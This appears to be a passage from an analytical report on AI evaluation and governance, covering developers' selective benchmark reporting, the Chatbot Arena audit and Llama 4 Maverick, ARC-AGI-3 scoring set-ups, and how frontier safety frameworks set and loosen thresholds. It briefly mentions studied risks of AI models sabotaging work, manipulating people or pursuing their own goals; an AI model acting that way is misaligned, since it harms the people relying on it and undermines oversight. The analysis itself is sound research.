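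Anthropic's 2026 system cards address part of this criticism. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two levels of biological and chemical risk. At the lower level, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and at the higher level, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached only the lower level. In June, it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5 and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

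This is more candid than simply stating that a model is safe, but the threshold is described in words rather than set as a pass mark, so two careful people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model can replace a rare expert. Anthropic seems to be moving away from pass marks on purpose. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of an earlier 2026 card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That may well be better science, since no single quiz can settle whether a model could help build a weapon, but it also leaves more to the developer's judgement.

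MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, points out that the risk determination depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. Outsiders will find these tests much harder to repeat than automated benchmarks.

### Other explanations for selective reporting

None of these counts measures gaming directly, and some of the patterns have innocent explanations. Developers sell different products, so they have reason to report different benchmarks. Baack and colleagues' dataset includes models that generate images, audio and video, and the maker of a video model has no reason to report a mathematics exam. Benchmarks also become obsolete quickly, because they no longer distinguish between models once most score near the top. About 72% of the benchmarks that developers used in 2025 were no more than three years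 old. Varied products and fast turnover would produce many benchmarks that only one developer uses, even if every developer were candid.

Those explanations don't account for some other findings, such as a developer labelling the same benchmark differently from one release to the next, or no longer naming its computing provider.

Decent evidence also suggests that the scores developers publish are mostly accurate. Epoch AI ran its own tests on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the scores developers had reported were close to its own, and it concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. GPQA is only one benchmark, and it is public and well known, so a developer that exaggerated its score could expect someone to notice. Still, the result suggests that developers are in a similar position to Grossman's apple seller, who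 can't lie about the box but can keep quiet, and that the main problem is which scores they choose to publish rather than false numbers.

In Dye's disclosure model, a firm can withhold a bad result because outsiders cannot tell it apart from firms that never ran the test. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta said that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber dangers but published no results. Readers therefore have more reason to be suspicious of Meta than of a developer that never mentioned such tests, although Meta may have withheld the results because they contained details that would help an attacker.

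Researchers could run each developer's models on the benchmarks that its rivals publicised. If developers consistently do better against their rivals on the benchmarks they chose themselves, they are probably choosing tests that suit them. The comparison would have to stay within one field, such as coding, because a specialised product would show the same pattern even if its developer chose benchmarks honestly. Records of the scores that developers obtained but didn't publish would be better evidence, and the operators of public leaderboards sometimes have them.

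## Leaderboard audits: what happens when a developer can choose among scores

In early 2025 an AI developer could test several unnamed versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, and publish only one of the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues at the AI company Cohere and several universities, is the most thorough attempt to measure how much developers gained from that choice. Cohere's own models are ranked on the leaderboard, and the audit began when its researchers suspected that one of these models was appearing in too few comparisons.

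### How votes become a score

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators, who have called themselves LMArena and now Arena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. If two models have scores A and B, the chance that the first beats the second is

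P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

A lead of 50 points means winning 57% of the time, and a lead of 100 means 64%. Many models have similar scores, so a difference that few users would notice can move a model several places.

Scores also vary by chance. Singh and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of about 347 ÷ √n for a score based on n votes against evenly matched opponents, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

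### Twenty-seven variants before Llama 4

Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names, see the results privately and withdraw a model at any time. To find out which developers were doing this, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025, prompting the models to identify themselves. The researchers voted only for ties, and Arena discards votes when a response reveals a model's identity, so the audit should barely have affected the ranking.

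"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. It attributes another 16 to Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. These attributions are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own experimental models, for example, identified themselves as ChatGPT. The figure of 27 may not be typical even for Meta, since it comes from the period before a big launch.

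Private testing itself was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

Meta's private scores never became public, so outsiders can't calculate what it gained by choosing. Singh and colleagues therefore simulated a developer whose variants had an average score of 1,200, and found that testing 20 and keeping the best added about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper still says 100 points for ten variants, apparently left over from an earlier version.)

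In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the result depended entirely on how much the simulated variants differed, which it said the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. LMArena simulated identical models, so its 11 points are entirely due to chance. For the same case, Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the figure. The exact best-of-50 average is 14 points.

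Real variants differ, though. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, one of the paper's illustrative values, and each gets 3,000 votes. The best observed score will average about 42 points above the group's mean. About 38 of those points reflect voters' real preference for the chosen variant, and about 4 are luck. If the 27 variants were identical, the gain would be about 13 points, all of it luck.

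LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the real part of the gain is no problem, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". That seems right, but the 38 points reflect improvement as judged by Arena's voters, which may not carry over to other uses. A rival that tested only one variant doesn't get those points, and the improvement helps users only if the developer releases the variant that earned them.

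An independent estimate is closer to Singh and colleagues' 50 points than to LMArena's 11. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resampled 4,676 Arena matches and estimated that choosing the best of 27 scores gains 32, 45 or 56 points, depending on the set-up. The gain would probably be smaller on the live leaderboard, because the median model there has 3,464 votes at launch.

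### Two live tests

Singh and colleagues also submitted Cohere's own models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. They do, and a 17-point gap is about what one would expect from chance. The test was meant to show that a developer who submits two copies can publish the higher score and gain a few places by luck.

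Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in quality. Both tests are very small because the researchers didn't want to use up more of the volunteers' votes.

### The Maverick that Meta ranked and the one it released

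Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In its announcement, which the software developer Willison reproduced, Meta praised the model's "performance to cost ratio" and in the same sentence cited a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version, which ranked second on the leaderboard, was not the model that people could download.

LMArena then tested the downloadable model. The Decoder (2025) reported that it ranked 32nd by 12 April, but cautioned that models' scores often differed only slightly. The thirty-place fall therefore exaggerates the drop in quality.

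The experimental version appealed to people partly because of how it presented its answers. LMArena can adjust scores for the length and formatting of answers, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that this adjustment moved the model from second to fifth.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article noted that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, but had not warned that the score didn't apply to the free model. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

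Evidence about intent came later, in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was leaving to found a start-up and was openly critical of Meta's AI operation, so his testimony isn't neutral, but insiders of his rank rarely say such things on the record.

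Maverick fits the definition of gaming well, because Meta advertised a higher score without a matching improvement in the model it released. Voting noise can't plausibly explain the gap between second place and 32nd. More votes for the experimental version would have made its score more precise, but that score still wouldn't have measured the released model.

### Learning from the voters' questions

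Developers can also use Arena to collect training data. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it, and more variants bring in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word the following month.

To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and had GPT-4o judge the copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

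| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (the paper's widely quoted "112%" gain), while general knowledge fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, not the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings correlate 98.6% with the Arena's. But that correlation is for existing models, and it could weaken once a developer trains on the same kind of prompt. The experiment shows that Arena data can greatly improve a model's answers to Arena-like questions, but not how many leaderboard points that would add or that any developer trained its models this way.

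Access to the data was uneven, with Google and OpenAI each receiving about a fifth of it. LMArena said the researchers put open models' share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%, but most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding its 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%.

The audit also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ranking because users' questions change, while a retired model keeps the score it earned on older questions. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the rest. The bias against open models was modest, with about 88% of them affected, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

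### What Arena changed

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. In July the operators began reweighting votes so that models which appear often don't dominate the calculation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a new "preliminary" tag, added on 18 September 2025, for any model that a developer tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model collects enough new votes.

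New votes reduce the effect of luck on a chosen score, perhaps slowly. If Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, a model with 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones still has 60% of the original error from luck. The tag does not reduce the advantage of choosing among different variants.

Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address the Maverick problem more directly. A developer that wants its score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs.

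Arena adopted neither of the audit's two main recommendations, which were to publish every score, including those of withdrawn variants, and to cap private variants at, for example, three at a time. Developers may still test several variants and see the results in private. Arena also has a commercial reason to please developers, as its changelog now refers to "our customers".

### One model, two published scores

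ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation that created it, runs the official tests itself in two set-ups. The standard set-up gives every model the same minimal software, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up uses the developer's own tools for managing memory. For OpenAI's models, these tools keep the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

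| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The GPT-6 scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other adapted scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't name the set-up behind Claude's 97.7%, but the score is too high to have come from the standard set-up. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the remaining standard scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

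OpenAI has a good case that the adapted set-up is the fairer test of ability. The company explained in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that it trains its models to keep their private reasoning, and that ChatGPT keeps it too. The standard set-up discards that reasoning after each move, so the model has little record of its earlier thinking. Customers don't use the model that way, so the standard score probably understates what they can get from it.

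The same adaptation makes comparison harder. Each developer's memory tools are different, so an adapted score measures the model and its software together, and a developer can raise it by improving only the software. ARC Prize defended its standard set-up on these grounds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The choice even decides who is ahead, since GPT-6.2 beats Claude on the adapted set-up and loses to it on the standard one. (A common set-up isn't perfectly neutral either, because it may happen to suit the way one company trains its models.)

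Choosing the higher score did much less damage here than in Meta's case, because ARC Prize published both GPT-6 scores on launch day and explained the difference. It also published results for all six levels of reasoning effort. Scores across those levels range from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted set-up and from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard one, so picking the best level matters far more on the standard set-up.

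The higher score got the attention despite the disclosure. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives only the 99.9%. ARC Prize's own results page lists one score per model, which puts GPT-5.6's standard 7.8% in the same column as GPT-6's adapted 99.9%. The gain on the standard set-up was 55 points in two months, but the column makes it look like 92.

### From leaderboards to regulators

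Luck alone gives a developer only a small advantage on Arena. If 27 identical variants received 1,000 votes each, the best would gain about 22 points by chance, enough to win 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. With 3,000 votes each, choosing among variants that differ in quality could add several times as many points as luck, but that estimate depends on an assumed spread in quality that only Arena and the developers can check. The largest effect was Maverick's, which came from ranking one model and releasing another, but it is a single case.

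These sizes don't transfer easily to the safety tests that developers describe in reports to regulators. Arena counts thousands of judgements from its voters, whereas a developer usually runs its own dangerous-capability tests, which can be much smaller. On these tests a low score suits the developer, and low scores are easy to get. If a model gets half the answers right on a 100-question test, the standard deviation of its score is 5 percentage points, so reporting the lowest of five independent runs would reduce the score by almost 6 points on average. The reduction would be smaller if the runs shared questions.

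Other differences should make developers more honest in regulatory reports. Meta risked only embarrassment over Maverick, whereas a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can break the law in California and New York. A high rank on Arena also brings publicity and customers, while a reassuring safety result mostly helps a developer avoid delay and extra safeguards. The incentive to misreport safety results may therefore usually be weaker, though it may be stronger just before a major launch.

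Data centre figures resemble Arena scores even less. An operator's yearly energy total contains almost no random variation, so the operator can't gain much by repeating the measurement and keeping the best result. It would have to change what it measures, as Meta did when it submitted a different version of Maverick to Arena from the one it released.

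## Document comparisons: how AI safety frameworks set and change their own thresholds

An AI safety framework is a metric that the developer defines for itself. The developer names the risks, sets the capability thresholds, picks the tests and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can also change any of these later. Anthropic went through all of these steps in less than six months for its latest judgement on biological weapons.

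### One judgement, from threshold to verdict

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2, the higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

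The threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, concerns replacing the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. According to the policy's footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, the experts might number in the hundreds, and the weapon would have to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

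To test this, Anthropic had people work with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, presumably as harmless stand-ins for weapons work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in one and 14 in the other thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake small variations on existing work for new ideas.

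If 15 working days are 120 hours, the model made the work more than seven times faster. But the feasibility scores suggest that it can't yet replace a rare expert. Anthropic's verdict is therefore plausible, and Mowshowitz agrees with it, but he wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The teams also reported significant trouble with the software around the model, which may have lowered the scores.

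METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before release, but only for its ability to do AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. After the same biology judgement on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR had urged Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests for the higher threshold and to run larger exercises with people.

Crossing CB-2 would have committed Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. It would not have had to cancel the release. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic also adds safeguards below the threshold, as it did for Mythos 5, and proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which bottlenecks a model removes. Mild consequences for crossing a threshold give a company less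 reason to game the verdict, but they also make the threshold less useful as a safeguard.

Anthropic had reworded the threshold in May. *CB Threat Models* summarises the April version as covering models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By July, the harm only had to be comparable to COVID-19, which made the threshold easier to cross. But the model now had to replace a rare expert, not just give significant help, which made the threshold harder to cross.

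The net effect of the change depends on the model. In June, within five weeks of the change, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is close to the April wording on ability, yet Anthropic placed the model below the threshold. The June statement doesn't show whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, because it doesn't specify how destructive the weapons would be. Anthropic (2026) explained the change only briefly, saying it was "to better track the threat model of concern".

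### A numerical threshold can be just as disputable

Anthropic has another threshold for models that automate AI research. A company crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation could plausibly have doubled the rate of AI progress.

In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). February's version 3.0 could also be read as referring to a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would be much easier to reach because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic ruled out this reading in April and described the edit as a clarification.

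In early November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Anthropic still judged that it had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz, who had accepted the biology verdict, strongly objected to this one. METR may not have measured what the policy's threshold measures, so its estimate doesn't prove Anthropic wrong. To cross the threshold, the rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Anthropic has to estimate both baselines itself.

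### Who scores the frameworks, and against what

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. METR records whether an element is present, not how good it is. (It is not a neutral observer of the genre, having introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.)

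The thresholds are hard to compare. The table shows how five companies each worded one of their thresholds for biological or chemical weapons, and what each compares the model with.

| Company | Who would get help | What the model would enable | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Making and using a weapon | Not specified in the threshold |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
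| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Additional harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | People with medium skills, or experts | A known threat for the former, a new one for the latter | Other available tools, including open models |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Complex laboratory work | What would happen without this particular model |

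The last column matters most. Suppose five models come out in succession, each raising a novice's chance of success by another 10 percentage points. The third model adds 30 points compared with 2021 tools and the fifth adds 50, but each adds only 10 compared with the best model already available. A company with a threshold of 30 points would act at the third model if its baseline were 2021 tools, but would never act if its baseline were the best available model.

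SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 51%.

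Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A numerical tolerance might be a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. The frameworks mostly use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so readers can't tell whether a company's safeguards meet its own standard.

The 51% ceiling suggests that part of the problem is immature science. On governance, combining the best practices would give a score of 75%, against a median of 20%. Companies could close much of that gap by copying one another, for example by appointing a senior risk officer. Only Anthropic had done anything similar. On risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, combining the best practices would give only 28%, against a median of 17%. No company did this well, so failing to estimate the probability of catastrophe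 is easier to excuse than failing to appoint a risk officer.

These percentages also depend on the scoring criteria. Stelling and colleagues took the criteria from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is one of their co-authors. They acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that a company may do more, or less, than its documents promise. They published quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can identify exactly what it disputes.

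The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers companies' practices as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed.

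Anthropic comes first in both rankings, but the rankings are not fully independent. The institute grades frameworks under four headings (risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance) that match SaferAI's four dimensions. The institute also has strong views, and one indicator elsewhere in the index is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

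### What the companies changed in 2025 and 2026

The experts' most serious finding about frameworks was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. Much of the changed wording concerns rival companies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research centre GovAI, traces this wording through successive versions up to October 2025. The table adds Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

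| Revision | Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No mention of competitors' models | Adopting the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations do the same | No detailed reason |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No mention of competitors' models | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones | The rival's release would limit how far OpenAI could reduce the risk |
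| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The February wording | That line is gone, but security may be lower if public models with similar abilities have weaker security | No detailed reason |
| Anthropic, February 2026 (version 3.0) | Anthropic would keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever others did | Some safeguards stay unconditional, while stricter ones become recommendations for the whole industry | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful set the pace |

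Google DeepMind's September revision partly reversed the February one. The company also extended its framework to cover models that manipulate people or pursue goals of their own.

Anthropic's rewrite was the largest. Its earlier policy committed the company to a required set of safeguards at each threshold. In February, Anthropic argued that this made little sense when developers are racing each other, because the public faces the combined risk from all of them. It said that if one company stopped to build better protections while others carried on, the world could end up less safe, and that company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted in the July version that this situation had not yet arisen.

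This argument is reasonable for pausing, which gives up ground to competitors, but weaker for filters and security, because a company can have both and still release models. Anthropic's policy partly reflects that difference. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company still commits to maintaining at least its existing filters, access controls and security for models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do. But some former commitments are now recommendations. For the higher biology threshold, Anthropic recommends security that could probably withstand well-resourced attackers, but no longer promises to reach that standard alone.

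The rewrite also committed Anthropic to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Anthropic plans to have outsiders review those reports, and in April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to approve its choice of reviewers. These changes make Anthropic more open, but they mostly commit it to describing its risks instead of keeping them below a fixed level. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company can change the policy's contents at any time, so the policy depends on trusting the company.

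### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Besides the companies in the table, they list Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, whose wording is vaguer. Amazon, for example, considers whether a model gives more help than "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include rival models.

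A company can reasonably argue that blocking dangerous instructions in its own model may achieve little if anyone can already get them from a rival's. To rely on this argument, the company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

Companies struggle to judge whether even their own models have crossed a safety threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model required stronger protections, but applied them anyway. It would know much less about a competitor's model. A rival may keep its safeguards secret for security reasons and exaggerate its model's abilities in public. Either could make it seem safer than it is for the company to relax its own safeguards.

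Total risk can also rise when the company has judged its rival correctly. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million users drops a safeguard, and a competitor with 100 million users follows. The number of people exposed rises from 10 million to 110 million, although neither model has become more capable. Williams and colleagues say that risks such as bad health advice and encouragement of suicide are likely to grow with the number of users. Attackers could also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither model could do alone.

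Small increases in risk can also compound. If each company in turn accepts 5% more risk than the current level, ten such steps raise it by 63%. OpenAI's clause offers some protection against this, because the company promises to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI could still lower its safeguards to just above the level of a careless competitor's.

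Anthropic's own clause first set out when it could loosen its restrictions, and now sets out when it aims to meet stricter ones. In 2023, it could loosen them only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in which case it would also push for US regulation. Since version 3.0, it has kept a minimum level of protection and aims to meet its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

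Anthropic used to need evidence that a rival was careless before it relaxed its standard, and now needs evidence that rivals are careful before stricter commitments apply. This change may matter more than the exact wording, because companies rarely know much about one another's safeguards. Without such evidence, the stricter standard used to apply by default and now does not.

### What the law adds to a company's own text

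SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside assessors and internal governance, but doesn't prescribe how strict that approach must be. The RAISE Act does the same.

The EU Code of Practice requires more of the thresholds themselves. Under the measure that METR quotes, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. This last condition is useful because it makes a company write down its next threshold in advance. It is less clear whether a threshold such as the ability to "functionally substitute" for a rare expert counts as measurable.

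The code also leaves room for competitor clauses. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing companies to compare their security with that of openly available models, but it is unclear whether companies may also compare their safeguards against misuse.

California, then, mostly holds a company to its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and such wording is hard to violate. In the EU, the AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the code is only one way to show that they have done so. An EU regulator could therefore in principle find a framework inadequate even if the company had followed it in full.

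A company can also decide which of its texts the law applies to. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses "catastrophic risk" there in its ordinary sense, not the one in SB 53. It covers legal requirements in separate compliance documents, one of which, the Frontier Compliance Framework, is named in its system card for Mythos 5.1. The penalties for breaking a framework therefore probably apply to the compliance document and not to the better-known policy, although no court seems to have tested this. The separation is practical because the two laws and the policy cover different risks, but it also lets a company put its more ambitious promises in a document that a regulator can't easily enforce. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to both documents.

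### Does 10^26 operations still catch the most capable models?

In California and New York, a developer has these duties only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders who rely on them may think the laws cover more models than they do.

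Whether those models fall outside the laws depends on what Kaplan counted. SB 53 counts the operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as those used in the original training. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to train and another 4 × 10^25 to refine therefore comes to 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered, although each stage alone is below the threshold. Most of the year's Claude models fall outside the laws if Kaplan's totals include every stage, as one would expect, but some may be covered if the totals include only the latest round of training on top of an older model.

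It is also unclear whether developers must count the computing used when an older model generates training data for a new one. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes it, but SB 53 does not mention it. The EU also presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so developers of models between the two thresholds can have duties under the AI Act but not under SB 53.

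SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue becomes a large frontier developer once it starts training a single model above the compute threshold, and Kaplan's "most" implies that some Claude models are above it. But the company's framework has to cover only its frontier models, and only the release of a frontier model requires a safety report. A company could therefore release its most capable model without either duty applying to it, if it trained the model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less careful company might not.

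Developers have commercial reasons to train models efficiently, so doing so isn't gaming, but it can quickly make a fixed threshold out of date. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, which is barely above the EU's threshold. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

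### Weakening or learning?

Companies have good reason to revise their frameworks as they learn more about their models, but it is hard to tell whether a revision reflects what they learned or weakens a commitment. Some revisions do both. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late under a rule that required them every three months. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That reason is sensible, and the new rule was also easier to meet.

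Anthropic made several revisions just as a threshold was about to matter, and that timing can raise suspicion. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before first applying the standard to a model. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that ruling out its AI research threshold for new models was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 of its framework followed two weeks later. It introduced the new biology threshold shortly before Mythos 5, the model to which the old threshold would have been hardest to apply.

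One would also expect this pattern from honest learning, because a company finds out that a threshold is badly worded when it tries to use it. Anthropic's conduct in February counts somewhat in its favour. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is broadly the kind of analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

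When the three companies tightened their frameworks, they mostly added risks to watch for or reports to publish. The promises they loosened were mostly the demanding ones, such as stopping development or matching security to the threat regardless of what rivals do. Competition explains this pattern better than new knowledge about measurement does, and Anthropic openly gave competition as its reason. Nothing the companies learned about their models' safety explains why they weakened these commitments, though they may well be right that keeping them while rivals did not would achieve little.

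Stelling and colleagues complain that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a justified revision from a weaker promise. Anthropic does better by publishing old versions and marking the changes in most new ones. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the revised biology and AI research thresholds among the changes since the previous report. These disclosures let outsiders see that the biology wording changed.

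To show what the company knew when it changed a threshold, a log of wording and reasons would also need to record which test results staff had already seen, and whether the same model crosses the old and new thresholds. For Mythos 5, Anthropic would have to state whether the model crossed the April threshold, and whether anyone had asked this before 26 May.

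## Scenario tests and case records: which AI incidents get reported

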